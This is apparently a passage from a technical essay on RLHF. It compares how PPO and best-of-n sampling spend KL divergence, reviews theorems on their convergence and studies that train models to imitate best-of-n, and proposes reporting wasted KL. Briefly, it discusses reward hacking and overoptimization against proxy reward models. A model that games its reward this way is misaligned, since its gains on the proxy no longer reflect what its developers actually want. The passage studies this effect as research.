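The quadratic fit for best-of-n and the logarithmic fit for reinforcement learning therefore suggest that the trained policies used divergence differently from best-of-n, and that the ratio of PPO's divergence to the ideal divergence changed during training. If that ratio had stayed constant, d would only have been rescaled, and a quadratic in d would have remained quadratic.

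The table shows the size of the change in an invented example. Best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and reinforcement learning has α = 0.5 and β = 0.165. These values were chosen so that both curves peak at 1.25.

| KL of trained policy | Gold gain | KL of best-of-n at the same stage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.08 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 57 | 1.25 (peak) | 6.25 | 9 |
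| 144 | 1.07 | 12.0 | 12 |

If a policy used KL less and less efficiently as training continued, its reward curve would change from the best-of-n form to something close to the logarithmic form. This would happen if the policy increasingly concentrated on a few responses, or if its wording habits grew stronger during training.

Wasted KL alone cannot explain all the measurements. It stretches the curve horizontally without changing the peak's height, but when the two methods were compared at equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

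### When the two ideal methods converge

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the exact optimum become equivalent as responses get longer. They assume that a response is m tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, and that each token has a fixed reward, which is summed over the response. The exact optimum may have a divergence of at most δ nats per token, and best-of-n draws n = exp(mδ) samples. The divergence between the two policies, divided by m, then goes to zero as m grows.

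The proof depends on token frequencies. Tilting changes each token's distribution from p to φ, which has a KL divergence of δ from p. The chance that m tokens drawn from p have frequencies close to φ is roughly exp(−mδ), so a pool of exp(mδ) responses contains about one such response. Responses with noticeably higher rewards are exponentially rarer and usually don't appear. Best-of-n therefore picks a response whose token frequencies are close to φ, and a policy with nearly the optimal reward must be close to the optimal policy. In an example with three possible tokens, responses of ten tokens and n of about 3, the average token frequencies under best-of-n were already very close to those under tilting.

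The policies still differ in that best-of-n makes tokens dependent, while the exact optimum keeps them independent. In the paper's two-token example with n = 2, the best token appears in each position 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, both would hold it 11% of the time, but under best-of-2 both hold it 8% of the time.

The theorem divides the divergence by the response length m, so it doesn't show that the two policies converge over whole responses. For Gaussian total scores, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with the same mean is the waste in the first table, which grows roughly like ½ log log n (this estimate is not in the paper). With log n = mδ, it grows like ½ log m, so the total divergence slowly increases with length even though the divergence per token vanishes. The required number of samples also grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, it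 is about 22,000 for 200 tokens and 10⁴³ for 2,000.

In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) drop the assumption that tokens are independent. In their model, each state depends on the previous one and can include a fixed number of recent tokens, and the reward is a sum over neighbouring states. The exact optimum is then a chain whose transition probabilities change with position, because each token affects later rewards. The same limit holds. Real language models also condition on earlier tokens, but they have far more possible contexts than any response has tokens, so this limit may be far from practical conditions. In addition, a reward model that scores whether an entire argument is correct doesn't compute a sum of local terms.

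For single-token responses, they also prove the earlier condition for the two policies to coincide exactly, which is that the reward is a constant minus an exponentially distributed quantity. Using randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues found a divergence between the two policies of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. They call this result striking, but the condition may explain it. Their rewards are logarithms of random probabilities. If those probabilities came from normalizing uniform random numbers, the rewards would have almost exactly the distribution for which the policies coincide, and the small divergence would be little evidence about real reward models.

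These theorems don't describe PPO, but they strengthen the case that best-of-n is close to ideal, which suggests that the inefficiency of trained policies comes from training.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

In 2024, three groups trained models to imitate best-of-n, which changes a network's weights just as reinforcement learning does. Their results suggest that much of the KL divergence wasted in reinforcement learning is avoidable.

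Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the best and worst of up to eight responses to each prompt. Their method, BoNBoN, combines two losses. One raises the probability of the best response. The other sets a target for the change in the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's. Theory determines this target exactly, and for n = 8 the log ratio should rise by 18 nats on average. Imitating the best responses alone gave only a marginal improvement. With the ratio loss alone, the model could lower the probability of both responses and shift that probability to other responses, and in practice it shifted to very long ones.

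The combined method had a higher win rate for its KL divergence than two direct alignment algorithms, DPO and IPO. When DPO and IPO were set to match its win rate, they nearly doubled the average response length. But the experiment didn't include PPO, so it doesn't show why PPO is inefficient.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* by using PPO itself to imitate best-of-n. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They gave PPO an objective based on the log quantile of the classifier's score among reference responses, instead of the score itself. They then pooled the runs from four training methods and identified those that no other run beat on both reward and divergence. In each of two such comparisons, the imitation method supplied 50% of these runs, while ordinary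 PPO supplied 4% in one and 33% in the other. Exact best-of-n still did better than any trained model.

The exact optimum of ordinary PPO's objective has the highest mean reward at every divergence, so runs that scored a lower mean reward than the imitation of best-of-n at the same divergence must not have reached that optimum. Changing the objective to use reward quantiles made PPO more efficient. One plausible reason is that quantiles put every prompt on the same scale and remove outliers, and reinforcement learning algorithms are known to be sensitive to the scale of rewards.

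In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) build up a large n in stages. Applying best-of-2 to a policy that is already best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so ten rounds give best-of-1,024. Each round compares the model with a recent version of itself, which avoids estimating extreme quantiles. One of their experiments used 16 reference samples per prompt, too few for a direct estimate to distinguish a response in the top 1% from one in the top 3%. They report that the method gave Google's Gemma models more reward relative to their KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did.

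They also conjecture that a reward based on quantiles resists reward hacking better, but they acknowledge that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization. A policy that imitated best-of-n perfectly would have the same gold-reward curve, including its decline. The other two studies don't test this, because Gui and colleagues selected training responses with the reward model they also used as ground truth, and Amini and colleagues evaluated sentiment with the classifier they optimized against. These experiments show that training can raise a proxy efficiently.

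### When KL is a fair common scale

KL is a fair scale for comparing methods that reweight responses by proxy score alone. Consistent with this, Aouad and colleagues found similar fits for best-of-n and exponential tilting, but they didn't compare the two at the same KL divergence, and they leave tests with trained policies to future work.

Comparing trained policies by KL divergence is fair only if they waste little of it or waste similar amounts. Even at very low divergence, the model that Choi and colleagues trained gained about half as much as an exact tilt. Gains there are nearly proportional to d, the square root of the divergence, so the tilt would have needed only about a quarter of the divergence to match the model's gain.

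Experimenters could report wasted KL, the amount above the minimum needed for the proxy gain, along with total KL. With Gaussian scores, a proxy gain of g requires at least g²/(2σ²) nats. For a run that gains 3σ with a KL of 40 nats, the minimum is 4.5 nats and the waste is 35.5. Without the Gaussian assumption, experimenters could find the minimum by estimating ψ(λ) from reference samples, but ordinary sample sizes allow this only up to a few nats. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward removes the waste from the comparison, but both methods must use the same proxy.

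Total KL limits how much any policy can gain or lose, because the bound σ√(2KL) holds however the policy was produced, but it is a poor guide to when to stop optimizing. In the invented example above, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats for best-of-n and at 57 nats for PPO. A developer who stopped a PPO run at 6.25 nats would get a gold gain of 0.87 instead of 1.25. A limit of 57 nats would be useless for best-of-n, which would need about 10²⁵ samples to reach it.
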